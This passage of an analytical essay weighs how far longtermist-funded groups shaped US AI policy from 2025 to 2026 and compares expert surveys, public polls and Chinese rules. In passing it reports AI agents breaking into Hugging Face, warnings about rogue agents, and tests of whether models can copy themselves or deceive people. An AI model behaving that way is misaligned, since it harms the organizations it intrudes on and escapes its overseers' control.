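| Digital-rights groups | The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the compromise could invite a flood of lawsuits |
| Longtermist-funded safety groups | Encode and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against it |

Senators' opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn gave up on the compromise, the ban was going to lose, and most of its supporters dropped it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, according to PBS. Measuring influence therefore requires finding out who persuaded the first few Republicans to oppose the ban.

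It is hard to find an opponent of the moratorium whose stated reasons came from the safety groups. Blackburn talked about children and privacy, and her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reported the threat from Greene, who defended states' rights. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter.

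PBS reported that Cruz blamed his defeat on China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". He apparently did not think effective altruists had beaten him, although he had spent months looking for the network's influence on Biden and would have had good reason to blame them. But his list is a poor guide to what happened, because it also left out the Republican officials who had opposed him.

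OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House for a federal law that would override state AI laws, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban on state AI regulation was "far too blunt an instrument". His article let senators quote an industry leader who opposed the ban, but many state officials had objected before it came out.

Dean Ball, a conservative who was then advising the White House on AI, had predicted the failure. He said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that he had told reporters in December 2024 that a moratorium wouldn't work politically and wasn't the right policy. Many Republicans distrusted technology companies because of earlier fights over social media, and some were worried about children. Ball thought a company asking for protection from state law would have to offer far more than published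 documents about its safety work. That would rule out exchanging a federal ban on state AI laws for rules like California's SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

In late 2025 supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again. Republican leaders considered adding one to the annual defense bill but gave up. Trump then signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. Lawfare linked the order's politics to a split between Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

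The Senate removed the ban in July 2025, as the longtermist-funded groups wanted, but it would very probably have done so without them. They may have had more influence in the later rounds, when Republicans who had already voted against a ban needed reasons to keep resisting the president, but there is little evidence for or against this.

### How Dean Ball wrote the Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump told officials to prepare a plan for keeping America's lead in AI (Brookings 2025). The White House asked for public comments, received more than 10,000, and published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Ball wrote most of the plan while at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He described how he wrote it in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from soon after he left the office.

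Ball joined the White House in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, and by late April he had a draft that was about 75 percent the same as the published plan. He spent most of the next three months in 20 to 40 separate negotiations with agencies, because he sent each one only the recommendations that concerned it. When two agencies disagreed, he usually decided between them. Each White House office saw the whole plan about a month before publication, but most agencies saw it only at the last minute. This process probably gave Ball more control over the text than the drafters of Biden's order had.

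Two weeks is too short to work out positions on several dozen subjects, and Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of the research before he arrived. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop policy, so advisers need to come in with "ideas fully baked". Anyone who influenced the plan therefore probably did so before April 2025, through articles and conversations that left no trace in White House files. Donors who fund think tanks hope for this kind of influence, and comparing government drafts would not reveal it.

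The public comments had less effect than one might expect from their number. Ball found a few of them extremely useful, particularly those on electricity for data centers, but he turned down many ideas he liked because he wanted to keep the plan short.

CSET, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among those that sent comments, according to Just Security. The Institute for Progress, another Open Philanthropy grantee, also sent comments. The table compares these groups' requests with the plan on four subjects that longtermist donors care about.

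| Subject | Longtermist-funded groups | AI companies | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Institute for Progress: more government capacity to test American and foreign models | Anthropic: government tests for security risks; OpenAI: voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws | The renamed AI Safety Institute should test frontier models for national security risks |
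| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | Institute for Progress: large research programs on reliability and security | Google: more federal money for research in general | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, should lead a program on interpretability and control |
| Gene synthesis screening | Funded biosecurity groups had wanted mandatory screening for years | Not a main request | Researchers with federal grants must use suppliers that screen orders and customers |
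| Chip controls | Institute for Progress: better rules and enforcement; CSET: action against illicit transfers | Anthropic: stricter limits; Google: lighter burdens on cloud companies | Stronger enforcement, and a study of chips that can verify their own location |

The longtermist-funded groups did well as measured by preference attainment, and better than Vance's speech had suggested they would. But Anthropic wanted much the same on evaluation and chips. Ball also said on *Scaling Laws* that some recommendations that looked controversial to outsiders were easy to agree on because the relevant agency already cared about the subject. Trump had ordered a revision of the gene synthesis rules in May, before the plan came out. Interpretability looks like the most distinctive match, since few people outside AI laboratories and longtermist-funded groups said much about it in 2025. But DARPA had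 run its own program on explainable AI under the first Trump administration.

The recommendations that longtermist-funded groups got on these subjects were also not binding. Ball called the plan a document of "shoulds" without any "shalls". The White House issued three executive orders with the plan, and those do bind agencies. The IAPP lists their subjects as "woke" AI in government, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI. The last two were industry priorities.

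Ball says he rejected a proposal from one grantee, the Institute for Progress, that the government lease federal land for data centers and require better cybersecurity in return. He disliked making the government a landlord that could write whatever it wanted into a lease, and he was glad that the administration had given federal land less emphasis than Biden had. But the idea partly survived. In September 2025, the Energy Department asked for proposals to build data centers at its Idaho laboratory and required a security plan with each one.

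Ball told Statecraft that the plan also takes no position on which chips America should sell to China and calls only for the government to enforce whatever rules it has. That summer, Trump let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, a decision the Institute for Progress opposed.

Ball thinks Republicans are "quite primed" to worry about the same things as AI safety researchers, such as whether people will stay in control of AI. He says Democrats need a story about how each risk affects unions and other groups in their coalition. He made a similar prediction in November 2024, so he is partly judging his own forecast. But he wrote the plan, and if he already believed this when he was hired, he could have included the safety recommendations without anyone lobbying him in office.

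### Mythos and the June 2026 order

The administration became much more interventionist after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), the White House prepared an order on testing frontier models partly in response to Mythos. Trump postponed the signing ceremony in May. Less than two weeks later, he signed a revised version of the order with little publicity (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

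Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the government helps choose those partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

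Longtermist-funded groups had wanted the government to test models before release since at least 2023, when Jeff Alstott of RAND recommended independent assessments to the Senate. But Trump's order doesn't look like their work. Biden's order covered models based on the computing used to train them, a method that people in the network had helped to develop, while Trump's covers them based on hacking ability. It also sets no test for biological weapons or for whether a model could escape human control, the two dangers that longtermist donors have spent most on. Groups they fund would probably have included both if they had controlled what went into the order. Its focus on hacking seems to be a response to Mythos, which was famous for that ability.

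Companies did influence the order's terms. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. beSpacific's *The details of Trump’s long-awaited, scaled-back AI order* quotes Fortune, which called the final order "substantially less aggressive" and saw this as a sign that the technology industry had pushed back successfully. A WIRED report, which the University of Georgia reposted as *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, found few substantive changes apart from the shorter period. If WIRED is right, the companies shortened the period by 60 days and briefly delayed the order but could not stop it. Two officials told WIRED that senior aides had persuaded Trump he couldn't put off a framework forever.

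### The models the government held back

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a less powerful public version that Anthropic had just launched. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations that the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the long-term default.

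Biden's White House took advice from RAND but did not adopt the power to hold back unsafe models that Alstott had recommended. Although Trump's White House despised the people who had given that advice, it used export law to hold models back. This is the natural experiment's most striking result, and it is evidence against the idea that such policies require longtermists in the White House.

It also hurt Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the network, more than anyone else. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that Ball had rejoined, argued that the supposedly voluntary program was in fact a mandatory licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of politics, agreed.

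Outsiders know little about who wrote the detailed rules. An official told CBS News that the framework was finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it. Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (August 2026) that many details of the process were confidential, and Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. A safety group, OpenAI or Google may have supplied the tests or some of the wording, but nobody can check until the documents come out.

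### The Accord that Zuckerberg drafted

Senior officials met almost daily to discuss possible guardrails in the months around July's break-in at Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The administration also circulated a draft order for an industry body that would regulate frontier developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

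On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

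Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted the accord, according to reports by Semafor (three sources) and Politico (five sources) summarized in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping. He discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent around a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Huang and administration officials helped shape the wording. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

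The safety groups had campaigned for outside checks in both Europe and California, and in the Accord six of the largest companies promised to use outside evaluators. That match alone does not show that the groups deserve credit for the Accord. The head of Meta drafted the promise, and his company had opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign Europe's code of practice. He had an obvious reason to offer something voluntary while officials were discussing guardrails.

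The safety groups may have had an indirect effect, since years of campaigning had made outside audits the natural thing for a worried company to offer. By then, the groups wanted much stronger measures. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered the Accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI.

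The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies set dates for its four main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is still not binding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

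Electoral pressure had grown in the meantime. Three days after the Democrats' large gains in the November midterms, the White House canceled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) linked the decision to the election and to voters' hostility to AI. The president had just seen candidates lose over AI, so he had good reason to want auditors in place by the new year, regardless of any lobbying.

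### What explains the timing

The dates make it possible to compare three explanations for the administration's change of course: advocacy, company lobbying and events.

| 2026 | Event or pressure | Federal action |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | White House begins work on a testing order |
| May | Technology companies push back | Trump postpones the signing |
| June 2 | Aides urge Trump not to wait | Executive Order 14409, with 30 days' access instead of 90 |
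| June 12 | Anthropic has just launched Fable 5 | Commerce forces it to withdraw two models |
| July and August | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Officials finish the testing framework |
| September 29 | More reports of safety failures; Zuckerberg's draft | The Accord |
| November 3 | Midterm elections | White House calls off the technology panel |
| December 3 | | Deadlines for the Accord |

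Events explain the timing best. The administration had done almost nothing to oversee frontier models for 15 months, but it issued an order within two months of Mythos. The break-in at Hugging Face came a month after the order, so it can't have caused it, but it is a good explanation for why officials were still discussing guardrails in September.

Company lobbying explains more about the content. It probably shortened the review period in June, and Zuckerberg's draft turned the September talks into a voluntary agreement. Some of the lobbying may have caused delays, but lobbying against oversight can't explain why the White House began to want it.

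Advocacy is the weakest explanation for the timing. Safety groups had been making much the same request for government testing for three years, so that request alone can't explain the sudden response. Their funding grew quickly in 2026, but Coefficient Giving's surge of grants came in August, after the June order. Advocates could still have mattered once Mythos appeared, because longtermist donors had already paid for much of the early work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

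Events and advocacy are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos and publicly explained why. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, and a company whose founders worried less about catastrophic risk might have released the model quietly or sold it without a warning. But the model's hacking ability was real, and another laboratory would have produced a similar model before long.

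### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for the rush of state AI bills. Regulatory capture usually means that a company shapes rules to its own advantage. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called that regulatory capture too.

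Amodei replied to the first accusation within a week. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is the better argument because anyone can check it in the law, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks, since a power to block training could hold back start-ups much as licensing would.

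The events of 2026 fit Sacks's theory badly. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos helped bring about federal oversight, but Anthropic was the first company to lose a product because of that oversight. If the warnings were a strategy, it went wrong within two weeks. The clearest case that year of companies writing their own federal rules was the Accord, which Meta's chief executive drafted with help from Nvidia's chief executive. Basu reported that Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

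### Problems with the experiment

The network kept a presence in Washington after Trump took office in January 2025, so the change of administration is not a clean test of its influence. Funded fellows still worked in Republican congressional offices, and Horizon continued placing people in agencies and think tanks. Some grantees kept informal access to the White House. Ball told his Statecraft interviewer, who works at the Institute for Progress, that he had sought advice from "people like you" on how to be effective in government. Seeking such advice is not the same as taking policy from a grantee, but it is more contact than was expected under a hostile administration.

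AI companies gave people with ties to the movement another way to reach policymakers. Anthropic lobbied directly, signed the Accord and sent representatives to the December meeting that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes. Officials who heard about catastrophic risk from Anthropic in 2026 may have heard many of the arguments that RAND had made to Biden's staff in 2023.

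An organization's influence can also outlast its access to officials. If a 2021 report convinced a defense official that AI models need testing, that official could still act on it in 2026 without having spoken to a longtermist for years. So even if a policy survives the network's departure, the network may have helped start it.

The biggest problem is that AI itself changed, and there is no comparison case in which Trump took office and models stayed as they were in 2024. Without Mythos, the reporting duty might never have been revived, and the same experiment would have seemed to show that oversight had depended on the network.

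Invented figures illustrate how much these problems matter. Suppose there was initially a 50 percent probability that federal oversight of frontier models depended on the network's access. Suppose also that oversight had a 20 percent chance of returning under officials who had shut the network out completely if it depended on that access, and a 60 percent chance if it did not. Its return would then cut the probability that access was necessary to 25 percent. But if the network had kept enough access to raise the 20 percent chance to 45 percent, the probability would fall only to 43 percent.

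## Evidence that experts, the public and other governments reached similar views

When a law matches a group's request, the group may have influenced lawmakers, or they may have reached the same view independently. The match alone doesn't show which happened. The most useful evidence of independent agreement comes from people who share the longtermists' fears about AI but had little contact with their money, arguments or vocabulary. Scientists, voters and the Chinese government have all expressed such fears, though some of them were much closer to the longtermist network than others.

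### Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, mainly because of his growing concern about AI risk, according to Campos and Schiff. He was 75 and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, so his career owed nothing to longtermist donors. He said recent language models had convinced him that machines might surpass people much sooner than the 30 to 50 years he had once expected. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. All of this suggests the technology changed his mind.

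Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, had closer ties to the network. He signed the pause letter, Open Philanthropy had supported his research center, and he had spoken at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017. But he had known the arguments for at least six years and made them his main concern only in the months after ChatGPT's release. The network probably helped make the arguments familiar, and he then came to see them as urgent because of the models.

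The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $9 million by then. Hundreds of professors signed, and few of them depended on the center for anything, so the funding doesn't make their signatures insincere. But the center chose the wording, the date and the people it asked. The statement was easy to sign because it was a single sentence that proposed no policy, and nobody knows how many researchers declined. It shows that many eminent people agreed, but not what share of the field did.

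At least one of the company executives who signed also had ties to the network. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, to Peter Thiel, who was the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute and became their first investor. Hassabis signed the statement more than a decade later.

### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organizer asks people who have not already agreed. The largest come from AI Impacts, a small research group that has also taken money from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent,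 according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

News coverage mostly reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was more critical. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and acknowledges that the group's terse description of an earlier round may have caused some of the misunderstanding.

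Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a similar question before the event. The AI Impacts median was a tenth of that, so the survey's sample can't have consisted mainly of people who were already very worried about AI, though they may have been somewhat overrepresented.

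AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy had just started its AI program, researchers also gave a median of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The questions were not identical, but there is no sign that seven years of grants, or the campaigns of spring 2023, made the typical researcher more worried. The surveys are some of the best evidence of convergence among experts, even though longtermist money helped pay for them.

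People connected with the network had asked such questions even earlier. Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, co-wrote *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer among people at conferences on human-level AI was 2040, only ten years earlier than the median of 2050 among the field's most-cited researchers.

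*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey by Severin Field, tested how much 111 AI experts knew about the network's ideas. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources. Most of those who were concerned therefore hadn't got their concern from the movement's technical writing, though they could have picked it up from headlines. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about such concepts. This could be because the arguments persuade people who encounter them, or because people who are already worried seek them out.

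### Experts who reject the longtermist picture

Field's paper also shows how widely prominent researchers disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the probability effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. An official could have found scientific support for almost any policy.

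Emily Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, goes further, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The term covers protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots, and she thinks scientists who talk of thinking machines are drawing on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. If she is right, a poll about "AI" and extinction may mostly measure how people feel about science fiction. Her argument matters less for rules about particular systems, because a government can test whether a language model can hack a bank regardless of whether the model is called AI.

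The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI matters but object to how longtermists think about it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and criticizes people who treat it as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the case against what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to its effects. They attribute this belief to many AI executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep people safe.

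They think people and organizations change slowly, and that this limits AI's effects more than the models' abilities do. They would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defense. Making AI systems do what their developers intend is only one part of the portfolio they want. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research to get early warning of its effects.

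The views of people who doubt the longtermist account of the future are better evidence of convergence than another signature from a worried scientist. Rishi Bommasani, one of these skeptics, also led the writing of California's expert report in 2025, so skeptics can evidently want many of the same disclosure rules as longtermists. The two groups disagree about slowing or blocking development, a policy that makes sense mainly if the models' abilities determine how dangerous the world becomes.

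### What Americans told pollsters

Public concern is harder to interpret, because answers change a lot with small differences in the question. The longest series of American polls on extinction is by the polling company YouGov, which asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter and three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It repeated the question that November, in 2024 and twice in 2025.

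| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | GPT-4; pause letter |
| November 2023 | 43% | Extinction statement; Biden's order |
| 2024 | 39% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | |

The share of respondents who were concerned fell for almost two years after May 2023, when the extinction statement made headlines around the world. It should have grown if that year's campaigns had caused a lasting rise in concern. The campaigns could have raised it briefly before YouGov's first poll, but YouGov had not asked the question earlier, so there is no baseline. The 6-point rise in spring 2025 is only just larger than chance would usually produce between two polls of about 1,100 people.

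YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, so the British data have a baseline. The share choosing robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in mid-2023, according to YouGov (2023). No other cause became more popular between February 2022 and mid-2023. ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement both fell within that period, so the poll can't show which was responsible for the rise. Even in 2023, far more people chose nuclear war (55 percent), climate change or pandemics than AI.

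The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) reports that it was 52 percent again in June 2026, with only 9 percent more excited. General unease rose sharply in the months when people first used chatbots and advocates first made headlines, then stayed level through three more years of advocacy and much larger grants. That fits a reaction to chatbots better than a response to sustained persuasion. However, Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe, and people who choose "more concerned" may be thinking of their jobs.

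In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The 30-point gap between this figure and YouGov's 43 percent does not measure growth in concern, because Quinnipiac's wording covers far more possibilities than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac also telephones random numbers, whereas YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for.

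Public concern probably did rise somewhat in 2026, but unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Break-ins by AI agents should frighten both liberals and conservatives, and AI safety organizations have courted both, so a gap that opened under a Republican president who is close to technology executives looks more like ordinary partisanship.

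Polls can exaggerate the effect of warnings because pollsters ask about a subject when it is in the news, so they tend to measure concern when it is highest. Quinnipiac's poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another September poll that followed warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out during a week of such warnings.

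In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, with more fear for the future in rich countries that have many daily users. These figures could mean that using AI makes people worry. But frequent users also read more about AI, including what safety groups say about it, so the figures don't settle whether people formed these views independently of those groups.

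### Who paid for the polls

The movement has paid for some polls. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with roots in effective altruism and funding from Open Philanthropy, polled 2,444 American adults two weeks after the first YouGov survey, partly to check its results. It estimated that 51 percent supported a pause on some AI research, compared with about 60 percent in the YouGov survey. A funded group that wanted to exaggerate public support would have been unlikely to publish the lower number.

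The Future of Life Institute's polling deserves more suspicion. In its 2025 survey, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, only 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference for slowing over stopping.

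Polls other than the funded ones also show public concern about AI. Roser compared five random-sample surveys by universities, news organizations and long-established pollsters, and in each one more people were negative about AI than positive. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent said so in an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research center. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent said companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down.

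The public also worries about somewhat different things than the donors do. In a Quinnipiac poll that asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Longtermist donors fund work on both dangers, but concern about the second made the movement distinctive. If its campaigns had taught the public what to fear, the 33 percent figure would probably be higher.

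### China

Governments outside the network's reach should provide a clearer comparison, and China is the most important of them. Chinese law puts foreign nonprofits under police supervision, and there is no known longtermist grant to anyone who writes China's AI rules.

China's State Council called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in its national plan of July 2017, when Open Philanthropy's AI program was a year old and CSET did not yet exist. The phrase is weaker evidence of similar views than it seems, because in Chinese policy "controllable" often means under state authority or independent of foreign suppliers.

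The binding rules that followed were mostly about content. China regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI in August 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the chatbot's answers must respect "core socialist values". In practice, officials test a model before the public can use it. China had the power to hold back AI products almost three years before the Trump administration used export law to do the same. China's reasons had nothing to do with extinction, so this is a clear case of a government reaching a similar kind of rule by itself, and a reason not to infer a motive from a rule.

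China's official statements about more extreme risks began in late 2023. That October, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which said that AI must remain under human control. In November it joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led text that warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. In February 2024 a Chinese technical standard told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological and chemical weapons. That July, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency plans.

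By then Chinese experts had had plenty of contact with Western safety groups. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese in 2015. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the extinction statement and then warned the UN Security Council about the same risk in July 2023. Since October 2023, meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell together with senior Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who has led a government committee on AI governance. The organization that convenes the meetings grew out of FAR AI, an American safety nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded. The founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works with Chinese laboratories on safety, was once an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

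The technical standard suggests how ideas could have traveled even without such meetings. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published results from a test of whether the model could copy itself. The Alignment Research Center, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had run the test. A Chinese official who read OpenAI's report could have picked up an idea that longtermist donors had helped to develop, without meeting a longtermist or knowing where the idea came from.

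Chinese leaders would not have accepted the idea unless it suited them. The Communist Party wants to control information, so it has its own reasons to fear machines it cannot control. Talking about safety at the UN also helps China present itself as more responsible than the United States, which restricts its access to chips. China's example is strong evidence that governments will regulate AI without longtermist money, but weaker evidence that they would have described the most extreme risks in the same terms.

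### Ideas that arrive before a decision

Political scientists call a network that spreads ideas in this way an "epistemic community." Peter Haas popularized the term in the early 1990s for experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and whom officials consult when the problem is new to them. Its members do most of their work before there is a decision to make. When officials need a definition or a test, the experts have one ready, and officials consider only the options they already have words for.

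*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, applies the idea to groups shaped by effective altruism and longtermism. It describes how they reinforce one another's beliefs at four "core sites": web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed argued that the community's members have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, and that this ensures they keep contributing to debates about AI wherever these take place.

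Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. They argue that the movement uses ranking and measurement to justify its choices and tries to influence the knowledge that experts produce. Campos and Schiff give examples of it succeeding. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes wrote most of the early influential articles on AI risk, and words such as "alignment" passed from them into research and then into policy. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million, much of it to train people and start organizations.

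None of the usual methods measures this kind of influence well. Preference attainment doesn't help when everyone, including the group's opponents, has adopted its concepts. Process tracing normally starts with the first draft, when the ideas may already be ten years old. If officials are asked who influenced them, they are likely to name the last person who explained a concept, because few people remember where they first met it. Grants for forums, courses and fellowships also have so many small effects that no single law depends on any one of these effects.

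The same process can make agreement look more independent than it is. If a professor, a company and a foreign regulator all recommend testing models for the ability to copy themselves, all three may have read the same report. Treating their recommendations as independent repeats the mistake of counting Cruz's six matches separately. South Korea's AI law, for example, took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree imposes safety duties on models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Korean officials could have borrowed that number from American law without any longtermist lobbying in Seoul. The number had come into American law from a small group of researchers and companies in 2023.

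If agreement with the network always counts as a result of its influence, the argument becomes impossible to refute, because nothing could show that anyone had reached the same view independently. It also overlooks competing communities that supplied officials with concepts. Campos and Schiff note that AI ethics researchers, who worry about bias and transparency, had unusual success in getting their concerns into government strategies.

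Haas found that Mediterranean countries did more about pollution where members of a network of scientists had gained posts in government. If the longtermist network works in the same way, countries where its members hold such posts should regulate frontier models earlier or more strictly than similar countries where they do not. Nobody has tested this by comparing countries, and the small number of AI laws would make the comparison difficult.

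The other test is how distinctive an idea is and when it first appeared. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably surpass people and take control, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Longtermist donors therefore did not originate the fear that AI could take control. Compute thresholds and tests for self-copying are much more recent, and both came largely from AI companies and longtermist-funded organizations.
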